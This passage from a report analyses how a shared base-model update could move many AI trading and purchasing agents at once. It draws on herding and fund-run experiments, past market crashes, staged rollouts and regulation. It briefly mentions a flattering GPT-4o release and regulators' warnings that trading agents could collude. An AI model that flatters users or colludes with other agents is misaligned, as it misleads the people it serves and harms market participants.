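The study repeated an experiment in which financial professionals had traded an asset that could be worth 0, 50 or 100. Informed traders received a signal that was right 70 percent of the time, and everyone could see the earlier trades. Before learning the signal, a trader stated what they would do if it was good and if it was bad. A trader who would buy in both cases while others were buying counted as herding.

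In the version where the traders couldn't be sure there was any news, 6 percent of the professionals' decisions were herding. The average for four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, was zero. The models followed their own signal in 97 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the professionals.

This was partly a failure to think about what others knew. In one round, most earlier traders had bought, and the price had risen to 62. Claude reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on average after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one. But the earlier purchases were also evidence of good news. Given those purchases, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was the most profitable choice either way.

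When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make the most profitable decisions, the models herded in 47 percent of cases, and the average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Owners who care about returns have good reason to use such a prompt, so the low rate of herding in the first test is a poor guide to a competitive market. The result also suggests that an update could have a large effect if it taught a model to draw conclusions from other people's trades without being told to.

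The effect of changing model versions depended on the market setup. When news was uncertain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both followed their own signals every time. In a simpler setup, where everyone knew there was news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 37 percent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71 percent. An owner who had tested the two models only with uncertain news would have found no difference. All four models are well behind today's, so the exact rates probably no longer hold.

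Hansen and Lee suggest that traders who rely on private information will react to news in more varied ways. This is plausible if the information differs between traders. But if a thousand agents form their opinions by having the same base model read the same company report, those opinions are not meaningfully private.

### Runs on a fund

Withdrawals from an investment fund come closer to the problem of a broken equilibrium, because whether an investor should leave can depend on whether others do. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Everyone should leave if the fund's investments are in very poor shape and stay if they are in very good shape. In between, there are two equilibria, everyone staying and everyone leaving, because each investor does best by doing what the others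 do.

The study compared language models with Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. When the fund's investment could default, the Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was sound enough to survive a mass withdrawal. Defaults were rare, but they made the algorithms too cautious.

For example, suppose staying pays 1.20 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.08, while leaving always pays 1. An algorithm that gives its latest result a weight of one-fifth will lower its estimate for staying from 1.08 to about 0.86 after a single default. It then chooses leaving, and an investor who has left rarely learns that staying would have been better. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too.

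The language-model investors never withdrew from a strong fund and weren't affected by the risk of default. In the intermediate range, some withdrew and others stayed, even though they were identical and had received the same instructions. Anand and colleagues analyzed the models' written reasoning and found that the models had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the same four researchers' summary of the study, explains that the prompt gave the models no basis for choosing between two equally plausible beliefs.

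Copies of one model can therefore fail to coordinate just when coordination matters. If a model is nearly undecided about whether others will stay or leave, a small change in training could cause a large shift in the same direction across most of its copies. Depending on the direction, the update could prevent a run or cause one in a fund that would otherwise have survived. The study didn't test this because it compared types of algorithm, not versions of one model.

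When each language-model investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's condition, their beliefs became more alike, and they more consistently made the same choice to withdraw or stay. Each investor used its reading to guess what the others had seen. Bakery agents with different stocks of flour, by contrast, would spread out their orders. Private data can therefore make agents less alike when the data describe each agent's own circumstances, but more alike when they describe something all the agents care about.

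### Feedback and shared foundations

Two preprints try to say more generally when similar AI traders would destabilize a market. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate how much such traders would increase losses in extreme events. Their multiplier is

1 / (1 − φρβ/k),

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation between the signals that AI gives them, β is how strongly prices feed back into the values that traders are trying to predict, and k is how far an order moves the price. A multiplier of 1 means no increase.

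If signals are correlated but price changes don't affect what is being priced, β is zero and the multiplier is 1. The correlation can still make prices more volatile, but losses are larger in this model only if price changes have such an effect, as when a falling share price makes it harder for a company to borrow. Meng and Chen put φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and find losses 18 to 54 percent larger. With k at 0.5, these values give a multiplier of 1.31. An update that raised the correlation ρ from 0.60 to 0.90 would increase the multiplier to 1.55 if k stayed the same.

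These are a model's outputs, not observed losses. Meng and Chen infer AI use partly from the growing similarity of institutions' holdings, which could have other causes. The role of k is also confusing. They say markets are less deep when more traders use AI, meaning that orders move prices more, but in their formula k falls as AI spreads, so orders move prices less.

As support, Meng and Chen compare institutions' quarterly returns in calm and stressful periods. Under stress, the spread of returns stayed about the same among institutions they classify as AI users but grew by 41 percent among the others. This fits the idea that AI users make the same mistakes at all times, but Meng and Chen note that their data include few crises and that quarterly figures are coarse.

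Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, study traders who make different forecasts from similar descriptions of the market. In their model, each agent turns market data into features, then weights those features to predict returns. If two agents use the same features with different weights, their forecasts may look independent for months. But if the shared features leave out something that matters only in a crisis, neither agent will account for it. Comparing forecasts in calm markets would therefore make the agents seem more varied than they are.

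Qiu and Han's model also includes something close to an updated base model. Each agent's way of turning data into features drifts toward a common foundation, which itself changes for reasons outside the market. If an agent closes 10 percent of the gap each day, half of a change in the foundation reaches it in about a week. This gradual adjustment resembles firms rebuilding their own systems on a new base model one after another. Agents that call a provider's model directly would get the whole change with their next request. Qiu and Han propose comparing groups of agents that have equally similar forecasts but differ in how similar their features are. They hypothesize that the groups with more similar features will sell together more often under stress.

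## Trading algorithms in 2007, 2010 and 2012

Firms traded by algorithm long before language models existed, so markets provide some evidence of what happens when many programs act alike or when one program suddenly changes. In August 2007, funds with similar holdings lost money at the same time. In May 2010, American stock prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In August 2012, a botched software update cost one broker more than $460 million.

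### August 2007: one fund's sales become another fund's losses

The funds that got into trouble in August 2007 were supposed to make money whether the stock market rose or fell. Their computers picked hundreds of stocks to buy and an equal value of stocks to sell short. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally for less. If the whole market drops by 3 percent, such a fund loses money on the shares it owns and gains about as much on those it has sold short. Yet by the middle of the month, newspapers were reporting that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost 5 to 30 percent.

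Hedge funds rarely disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind on about 3,600 American stocks. Every day, the strategy gives stock i the weight

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R_m)/N,

where Rᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day, R_m is the average return of all the stocks and N is their number. A positive weight means buying and a negative one means selling short. The strategy therefore buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners, and it profits when their prices partly move back.

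Funds magnify small profits with leverage, which means taking positions larger than their own capital. A fund with $25 million that owns $100 million of stocks and has sold another $100 million short has leverage of 8 to 1. Competition had made high leverage tempting by reducing returns. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57 percent a day in 1998 but only 0.15 percent in 2006, so a fund needed leverage of nearly 8 to 1 in 2006 to match what it earned at 2 to 1 in 1998. The table shows the strategy's returns in the worst week.

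| | Leverage of 2 to 1 | Leverage of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday, 6 August** | 0.50% | 2.01% |
| **Tuesday, 7 August** | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| **Wednesday, 8 August** | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| **Thursday, 9 August** | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| **Friday, 10 August** | 5.92% | 23.67% |
| **Sum for the week** | −0.43% | −1.72% |

A highly leveraged fund would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. If it then closed its positions, as many funds did at least in part, it would have missed most of Friday's recovery.

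Khandani and Lo think the losses began when somebody had to sell a large portfolio of this type in a hurry. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in the market can't explain the first losses. The rebound on Friday suggests that the strategy itself still worked. They suspect that a firm with losses on risky mortgages sold its stocks because those were easiest to sell.

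Suppose Fund A and Fund B own the same cheap stocks and have sold the same expensive ones short. Fund A needs cash, so it sells the cheap stocks, which lowers their prices, and buys back the expensive ones, which raises theirs. Fund B has $25 million of capital, owns $100 million of the cheap stocks and has sold short $100 million of the expensive ones. If all these prices move by 2 percent, it loses $2 million on each side. Its capital falls to $21 million, and its leverage (total positions divided by capital) rises from 8 to about 9.5. To get back to 8, it must close about $32 million of its positions. It makes the same trades as Fund A, which moves prices further against every other fund with similar holdings.

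The funds could hold the same stocks without knowing about each other. Khandani and Lo think the holdings overlapped because the funds had found the same profitable patterns in the same historical prices, and because many used the same commercial risk software. The quality of the shared strategy hardly matters. In their hypothetical example, several large funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and sell short every stock with an even one. If one of these funds has to close its positions quickly, all of them lose money.

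Similar strategies alone weren't enough to cause this. Khandani and Lo also ran their simulation through August and September 1998, when Russia's default caused ruinous losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The simulated strategy showed little sign of stress. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and stocks, less money followed such strategies, and funds used less leverage.

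In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the selling more precisely. They found signs that funds had started to reduce their positions in July. A short wave of selling lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until about 1 p.m. The heaviest losses came on 8 August. Khandani and Lo believe that some of the traders who normally buy what others are selling had withdrawn by then. Hedge funds had taken over much of this work from the exchanges' official market makers but had no duty to keep trading when it became unprofitable.

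The recovery probably began because the forced sales had ended and new buyers had noticed the bargains. By the close on 13 August, all five portfolio types that Khandani and Lo tracked were within 2 percent of their value on the morning of 8 August.

Both papers use prices and simulations to infer what funds did, and neither identifies the first seller. Khandani and Lo also consider it possible that the losses began with several managers rather than a single fund. These managers may have decided in early August to cut their risk, without realizing how many others held the same stocks. That would be closer to the common shift that a model update can cause, but the managers would have been reacting to bad news about mortgages, not to a change in their software.

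### May 2010: a large order and very fast traders

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 erased more than a trillion dollars of stock market value within half an hour, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* Most of that value returned the same afternoon. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), completed the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

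Investors were already nervous about Europe's debts when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It could have used a broker or managed the sale itself, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, but it chose an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The algorithm took about 20 minutes to sell as many contracts as the company had once sold in more than five hours.

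High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Their programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions for long. The firms accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by about 3 percent. Few other buyers were left, so the firms increasingly traded with each other, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

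Rapid trading of this sort distorts the pace of an algorithm that sells in proportion to trading volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm tries to sell about 9,000 in the next, whether the trades brought in new buyers or only moved the same few thousand contracts back and forth. The fast traders' sales to each other could therefore make the large seller sell faster when it had almost nobody to sell to.

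Liquidity, the amount that people can trade without moving the price much, had nearly vanished by then. Buyers' standing orders for E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, an automatic circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Circuit breakers halt or slow trading when prices move too far or too fast, and regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual stocks. New buy orders arrived during the pause, and the price soon began to rise. The mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling by the same rule until about 2:51, but the market now absorbed its sales without trouble.

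Individual stocks had a second crisis. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so staff could check for bad data or unusual risks. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but so many firms paused or withdrew at about the same time that some stocks had almost no genuine buyers. Orders then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60 percent away from the prices of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later canceled them.

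Experts still disagree about what caused the crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund company, pointing out that its order made up only 1.3 percent of that day's E-mini volume. The regulators' figures show that the company had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the five-second halt. It sold more than half of the order while the market was recovering, so the size of the order alone can't explain the fall. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, likewise found "no one culprit" and described a jittery market in which sellers already had trouble finding buyers.

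In 2015, American authorities blamed part of the 2010 crash on Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. But the authorities also said he had switched off his main program about five minutes before prices reached their low, so his orders can't have directly caused the last and steepest fall, though they may have weakened the market beforehand.

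The role of the fast traders is also contested. For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and their emphasis changed between drafts. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. In a 2014 draft, they wrote more specifically that fast traders had contributed by trading immediately, ahead of slower participants. For example, when buyers' orders at the current price are nearly used up, a fast trader may sell to the last of those buyers and then offer to buy at a slightly lower price. The final version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, emphasizes that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

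These findings are compatible, because the same reaction that only moves the price a moment sooner on a quiet day can speed up a fall when sellers greatly outnumber buyers. So whatever set off the crash, it didn't require a change in how the fast traders' programs worked.

### August 2012: the server that kept the old code

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American stocks. The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To join it, Knight rewrote part of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, describes what went wrong.

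Knight's new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. When trading began on 1 August, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

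Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. As a result, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

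At about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, and they had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm also had no automatic control to stop the router when its total positions grew too large.

Knight's attempt to undo the update made things worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but customers' orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring an old version is safe only if the systems and inputs around it are still compatible. An AI agent's owner could face a milder form of this problem if the provider restored an old model after the owner had rewritten the agent's prompt for the new one.

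The episode also shows that a component can become dangerous without changing. The eighth server ran the same code as the week before, but the orders it received had a new meaning. Changes in data and instructions can also affect a pinned agent, though an unfamiliar instruction doesn't usually reactivate a function from nine years earlier in a language model, as it did on the server.

Knight's trades gave some investors worse prices than they would have got otherwise, and gave others better ones. In 37 stocks, those trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. But the SEC describes no chain of failures at other firms. The trouble ended when Knight stopped sending the orders, and Knight bore the loss of more than $460 million. It later merged with another trading firm, and the SEC announced in October 2013 that Knight had agreed to pay a further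 $12 million in a settlement over its poor safeguards (SEC, 2013).

### How closely these events resemble a model update

| | August 2007 | May 2010 | August 2012 | Update to a shared base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What was shared** | Positions, across funds | Reactions to falling prices, across firms | Code, within one firm | A base model, across firms |
| **Simultaneous change** | No, funds reacted to each other's sales | No, firms reacted to the same falling prices | Yes, but only within one firm | Yes, for agents that switch together |
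| **Speed** | Days | Minutes | 45 minutes | From the next request to several weeks |
| **What stopped it** | Sales ended and new buyers arrived | A five-second halt and new buyers | Knight shut off the orders | A rollback, or other participants who absorb the shift |

The events of 2007 and 2010 are good evidence that similar strategies can amplify a shock. Both times, many firms made choices that were reasonable on their own, such as reducing leverage after a loss or pausing trading after a strange price. Together, these choices deepened the fall. An update that made thousands of trading agents sell could start the same process and draw in firms that never used the updated model.

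None of the three episodes began with an update shared across firms, so they can't show how likely such an update is to start a crash or how large its first effect would be. Only Knight's losses began with a software update, and the cause was an incomplete rollout at that one firm. Knight would presumably have avoided the losses if all eight servers had received the new code. But a base-model update could cause trouble even if the provider installed it perfectly, because the intended new behavior might itself disrupt the market.

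The amplification in 2007 also depended on leverage. A bakery's purchasing agent that pays too much for flour loses some of its owner's money, but no lender then forces it to sell its flour and push down the price for other bakeries. Trading agents with borrowed money therefore resemble the funds of 2007 much more closely than purchasing agents do. The pauses of 2010 are probably a better comparison for purchasing agents. An update that made many agents wait whenever a price looked unusual could leave a supplier with almost no customers after an ordinary price change.

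Recovery might be harder after an update than it was in 2007 or 2010. The mutual fund company had a fixed number of contracts to sell, and its selling ended when they were gone. An update that makes agents hold fewer shares would also cause limited selling. But if the update makes them interpret all news more pessimistically, they could start selling again with every company report until the provider corrects the model. The recoveries of 2007 and 2010 also depended on buyers who saw that prices were too low and had the money to buy. If most of those buyers rely on the updated model too, they may agree that the low prices are right, much as the simulated traders with the same false commentary did.

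## Measures that limit simultaneous change

Providers, owners and regulators can slow the rollout of an update, make agents less alike, change how a market responds to a sudden shift, or test a new version on groups of agents. They don't have to wait for new buyers to stabilize a market. Financial firms already have to follow some rules of this kind, but regulators wrote them for trading software and cloud services, not for base model updates.

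### Releasing an update in stages

Owners who pin their agents to a model version until it is retired must all switch by the same date. A provider can give them different deadlines, but must then run the old version for longer. It can also release the new version to a small share of agents first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file of new detection rules to its customers' Windows computers all at once rather than in stages. The file made CrowdStrike's software look for 21 values where there were only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by the time CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of its customers and waited an hour, the number would have been closer to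 85,000.

Many CrowdStrike customers had deliberately stayed a version or two behind on the main program. They still received the new detection-rule file, because CrowdStrike distributed detection rules separately. A provider's new filter can similarly reach agents pinned to an older model version. CrowdStrike later promised to release these files in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them.

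A change in what agents buy is harder to notice in a small trial than a crash, which is obvious on the first machine. In the earlier lamp example, an update cut one lamp's share of purchases by the provider's agents from 35 to 10 percent, and the seller lost 100 sales a day. If only 1 percent of those agents had received the update, the seller would have lost one sale a day, far less than the normal daily variation. The provider could still detect the change, but only if it recorded purchases and compared the updated agents, 10 percent of which would choose this lamp, with the others, 35 percent of which would. Without such a comparison, a small trial can look fine, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o did.

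Early stages can also look harmless because they stay below the tipping threshold. If an update that makes agents play safe reaches 1, 5 and then 20 percent of them in the stag hunt, the others still save $3.96, $3.80 and $3.20 by cooperating, more than the $3 they would save by playing safe. Playing safe saves them more only once the release passes 25 percent. Someone who tracked the other agents' savings could predict this, but those agents may belong to a rival provider's customers. Each stage also has to last long enough for the effects to appear. A one-day stage would miss most of the early flour orders in the bakery example, which arrive over a week or two.

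Staging also creates a period in which old and new versions meet. Suppose an update makes agents write delivery dates with the month first, while the old version puts the day first. If a share p of agents has the update, two agents that meet at random use different formats with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is highest when half of them have switched. If the provider updates another 10 percent each day and every agent deals with one partner a day, the average agent has 3.3 mismatched dealings before the release is complete. If everyone switched overnight, there would be none. Sweden could hardly have moved its trucks to the right side of the road a week before its cars, and Knight Capital's trouble began with seven servers on new code and one on old. A provider should therefore stage changes in judgment, such as how cautious an agent is, but announce a date for changes in shared formats.

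A provider can also update agents one market at a time, starting with a small one. Agents that deal with each other then stay on the same version, and the provider sees what happens when a whole market shifts. But the first market bears the risk for the others, and the provider may not know which market an agent trades in.

Speed sometimes matters more than caution when releasing an update. In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) cited CrowdStrike as a case of patching that itself caused disruption, but also warned that attackers can study a released patch to find the weakness it fixes, which remains in systems that haven't installed the patch. A slow release of a security fix to a base model could give attackers the same opportunity. Hedgeweek reports that the Bank also expects AI to require more software upgrades across the financial sector, raising the risk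 of disruption during those upgrades.

### How much a second vendor helps

Splitting agents between vendors reduces the variance floor, but by less than one might hope if the vendors' models are themselves correlated. Let s be the share of agents on vendor A's model and 1 − s the share on vendor B's. In a large market, two randomly chosen agents use the same model with probability s² + (1 − s)². If the correlation is ρ₁ between agents on the same model and ρ₂ between agents on different models, the floor is

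σ²{[s² + (1 − s)²]ρ₁ + 2s(1 − s)ρ₂}.

Begin and colleagues' measurements give 0.68 for ρ₁ and 0.40 for ρ₂. With σ² = 1, an even split lowers the floor from 0.68 to

0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.54.

That is a 21 percent reduction in variance, which makes a typical swing 11 percent smaller. The last column of the table shows how much diversity would help if different vendors' models were uncorrelated.

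| | Floor with ρ₂ = 0.40 | Floor with ρ₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **One vendor** | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| **Two vendors, 80 and 20 percent** | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| **Two vendors, 50 percent each** | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| **Ten equal vendors** | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The exact figures from Begin and colleagues' small models won't apply to purchasing or trading, but the limit will. Adding vendors can't lower the floor below ρ₂σ², and the first few bring most of the improvement.

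In the freight simulation, mixing three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on crowding, which is a reason not to expect more. But the simulation kept every model unchanged. If agents are split evenly between two vendors and only vendor A changes its model, the market's average behavior shifts half as much as it would if every agent used vendor A's model, however similar the two models were before. The drawback is that updates then come from two companies, which can make a break more likely if each company alone serves enough agents to cause one, as the stag hunt showed.

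Owners have little reason to pay for this diversity. A firm that tests and maintains agents on two models bears the whole cost, while a steadier market benefits its rivals just as much. Requiring firms to have two suppliers wouldn't necessarily create diversity. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank said in November 2026 that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. A firm could follow this advice by keeping a second vendor in reserve, but if every firm did so, they could all still be using the same model on an ordinary day.

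### Randomized decisions and varied prompts

Randomization protects individuals better than it protects a market. In the example of ten lenders with one model, all ten approved an applicant who scored 62, then refused the same applicant after an update lowered all scores by 5 points. Suppose each lender instead made its own random decision, with a chance of approval that rose linearly from zero at a score of 50 to 100 percent at 70. The update would lower this applicant's chance at each lender from 60 to 35 percent, but the chance that all ten refused would be about 1.3 percent (0.65¹⁰).

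Total lending would fall just as much as before if scores are spread evenly over this range, because drawing lots doesn't remove the common shift. Lenders would also approve some people who scored 52 and refuse some who scored 68. They would probably find this hard to explain to someone who was refused while a neighbor with a lower score got a loan. The draws must also be separate, because if all the lenders bought the lottery from the same software company and it used the same random numbers, an applicant with one unlucky draw would again be refused everywhere.

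Begin and colleagues found that different prompts can make agents less alike. However, arbitrary roles can also make it harder for agents to match on purpose. Owners can avoid this problem by writing down what they want. A shop that tells its agent which suppliers it prefers and how much stock to hold leaves fewer choices to the base model, so an update has less to change. This takes the owner some time, and it won't produce much variety if everyone copies the same template.

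### Keeping a shift from growing

A market's rules can limit the consequences of an update, though they can't stop it from changing the participants. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left worked well in the freight simulation because the agents placed their requests one after another. Similar information wouldn't help the 100 delivery vans in the earlier example if they all read the same traffic report at the same time and crowded onto the other road. Letting a random tenth of the vans reconsider their routes each day would keep the roads nearly balanced, but the vans would take longer to respond when a road was closed.

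Position limits, which cap how many contracts one trader may hold, can fail to prevent crowding among firms that use the same base model. The CFTC sets these limits for futures on commodities such as corn and crude oil, and traders must add together the accounts they own or control. Firms that share a base model don't own or control each other's accounts, so they don't have to combine their positions. If the limit is 1,000 contracts and an update makes 500 firms each buy 100, they acquire 50,000 contracts without anyone coming close to the limit. Adding up positions by base model would catch this, but one firm's purchases could then block another's, and the firms might not know that they shared a provider.

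Circuit breakers limit price movements whatever their cause. In April 2013, after the flash crash, American exchanges began to phase in a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is normally 5 percent either way, so a stock that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95 or above $105. If buyers don't take up the shares offered at $95 within 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops trading in all stocks for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent the market closes for the day.

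Price bands limit how fast a stock's price moves, not how far. A stock that fell steadily by 4 percent every five minutes would stay inside its moving band and could lose almost 40 percent in an hour without a pause. An update that made agents sell a little after every company report might never trigger a pause. Halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, which they can't do while either is halted.

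A well-known objection is that expecting a trading halt can hasten selling. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described in 1994 how this might happen. An investor who needs cash by the end of the day would normally sell gradually, but if the price is close to the level that triggers a halt, she sells everything immediately. When others do the same, the price reaches that level sooner. This seemed to happen in China in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

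China's two limits were unusually close together, so investors had good reason to rush to sell once trading resumed after the first halt. American experience is more favorable. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered the 7 percent halt on four days in March 2020, and a working group of the exchanges concluded the following year that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rule. Agents on one model could make the rush to sell worse than it was in either country, because they might all decide to sell at the same distance from the limit. An update that made them more averse to being unable to trade would then shorten the time between halts.

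A trading halt is also less likely to correct a shift caused by a model update. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second halt gave buyers time to arrive. If an update has made agents' forecasts too pessimistic, the forecasts will be just as pessimistic five minutes later, and reversing the update may take much longer than that. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o after deciding to do so. Exchanges would have to halt trading for much longer or stop the agents from trading.

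Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to have a kill switch, a function that immediately cancels all their unfilled orders. It would have helped Knight. A market-wide switch for faulty AI models is still only an idea. Its main drawback is that it would stop the faulty agents from buying as well as selling, and when many traders withdrew at once in 2010, some stocks were left with almost no genuine buyers. An exchange could instead stop only agents on the faulty model, but it would need to know which ones they were. EU exchanges already require members to mark which algorithm produced an order. Naming the base model too would be a modest addition, except where a firm doesn't know which model its software supplier uses.

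### Testing a version on a crowd

Before releasing a new version, a provider could run thousands of copies of it in simulated markets, giving each copy a different owner's prompt, data and memory. The simplest test is to give old and new copies the same tasks and average the signed changes in behavior to estimate the common shift. The provider could then mix the versions, raising the new one's share of agents from 10 to 25 to 50 percent, to see whether a convention collapses at some share. Agents should keep the memories they formed under the old version, since agents running Llama 3.1 abandoned a convention that agents running Llama 3 had kept.

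These trials need many repetitions. In the freight simulation, the top three carriers' final share had a standard deviation of probably about 9 points across runs on one model. A tester would need about 50 runs of each of two versions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them. Using the same carriers and loads for both versions would reduce that number, because most of the variation came from which carriers and loads were drawn.

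No major provider appears to report trials like this. The reports that accompany new models mostly describe how a single agent performs or how a team of agents completes a joint task, rather than how large numbers of separately owned copies affect one another. A provider also can't see its customers' private data or its rivals' unreleased models, so even a careful trial would leave out part of the market.

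Central banks have started on part of this work through *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market, compares them with managers that follow fixed rules, and examines which conditions strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. According to a one-page project outline, the researchers will also test interventions and publish a report on the method. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had reported no results. It compares kinds of agent, but its simulated market could also be used to compare an old version of a model with a new one.

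### Rules that already apply

EU trading firms must have a method for testing an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it, and must set limits in advance on its orders and positions. A firm can easily follow the testing rule when it writes the update itself or pins its agents to a dated version of the model. If the provider changes the model without notice, the firm's agents begin trading on the update before the firm knows about it.

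The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in effect since January 2025, lets European authorities inspect technology companies that many financial firms depend on. It also requires each firm to consider whether it could replace a supplier before relying on it for an important function. The authorities' first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on it, though financial firms can buy their models through some of the listed cloud companies.

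Britain has had similar rules since January 2025, and one comes close to covering model updates. It requires critical suppliers to have a sound process for changing their services, including testing the changes. But it applies only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical, and a year later the Treasury hadn't designated any, as Parliament's Treasury Committee complained. Both sets of rules also concentrate on keeping services running and secure, so they might not count it as a disruption if a model became more pessimistic but still answered every request on time.

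### What regulators are considering

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She said simulations could help answer that question, and also whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. For example, an agent might score lower for selling heavily into a falling market. If only one owner adopted such a goal, that owner would lose business to the others. If a provider trained it into a shared base model, every owner would get it at once, just as they would get a bad update.

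Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further that September and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that on 9 November he asked for "more extensive model testing" before and after release and for better reporting of incidents. He was speaking about the dangers of AI in general, especially cyberattacks, so this was not a proposal to test many agents together.

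Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has worried about correlation for longer. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discusses trading agents based on neural networks. According to the news site FIN, one of Hall's two main concerns was that these agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated. He returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a Bank of England speech from November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that this time he also warned of collusion and of a threat to the supply of liquidity.

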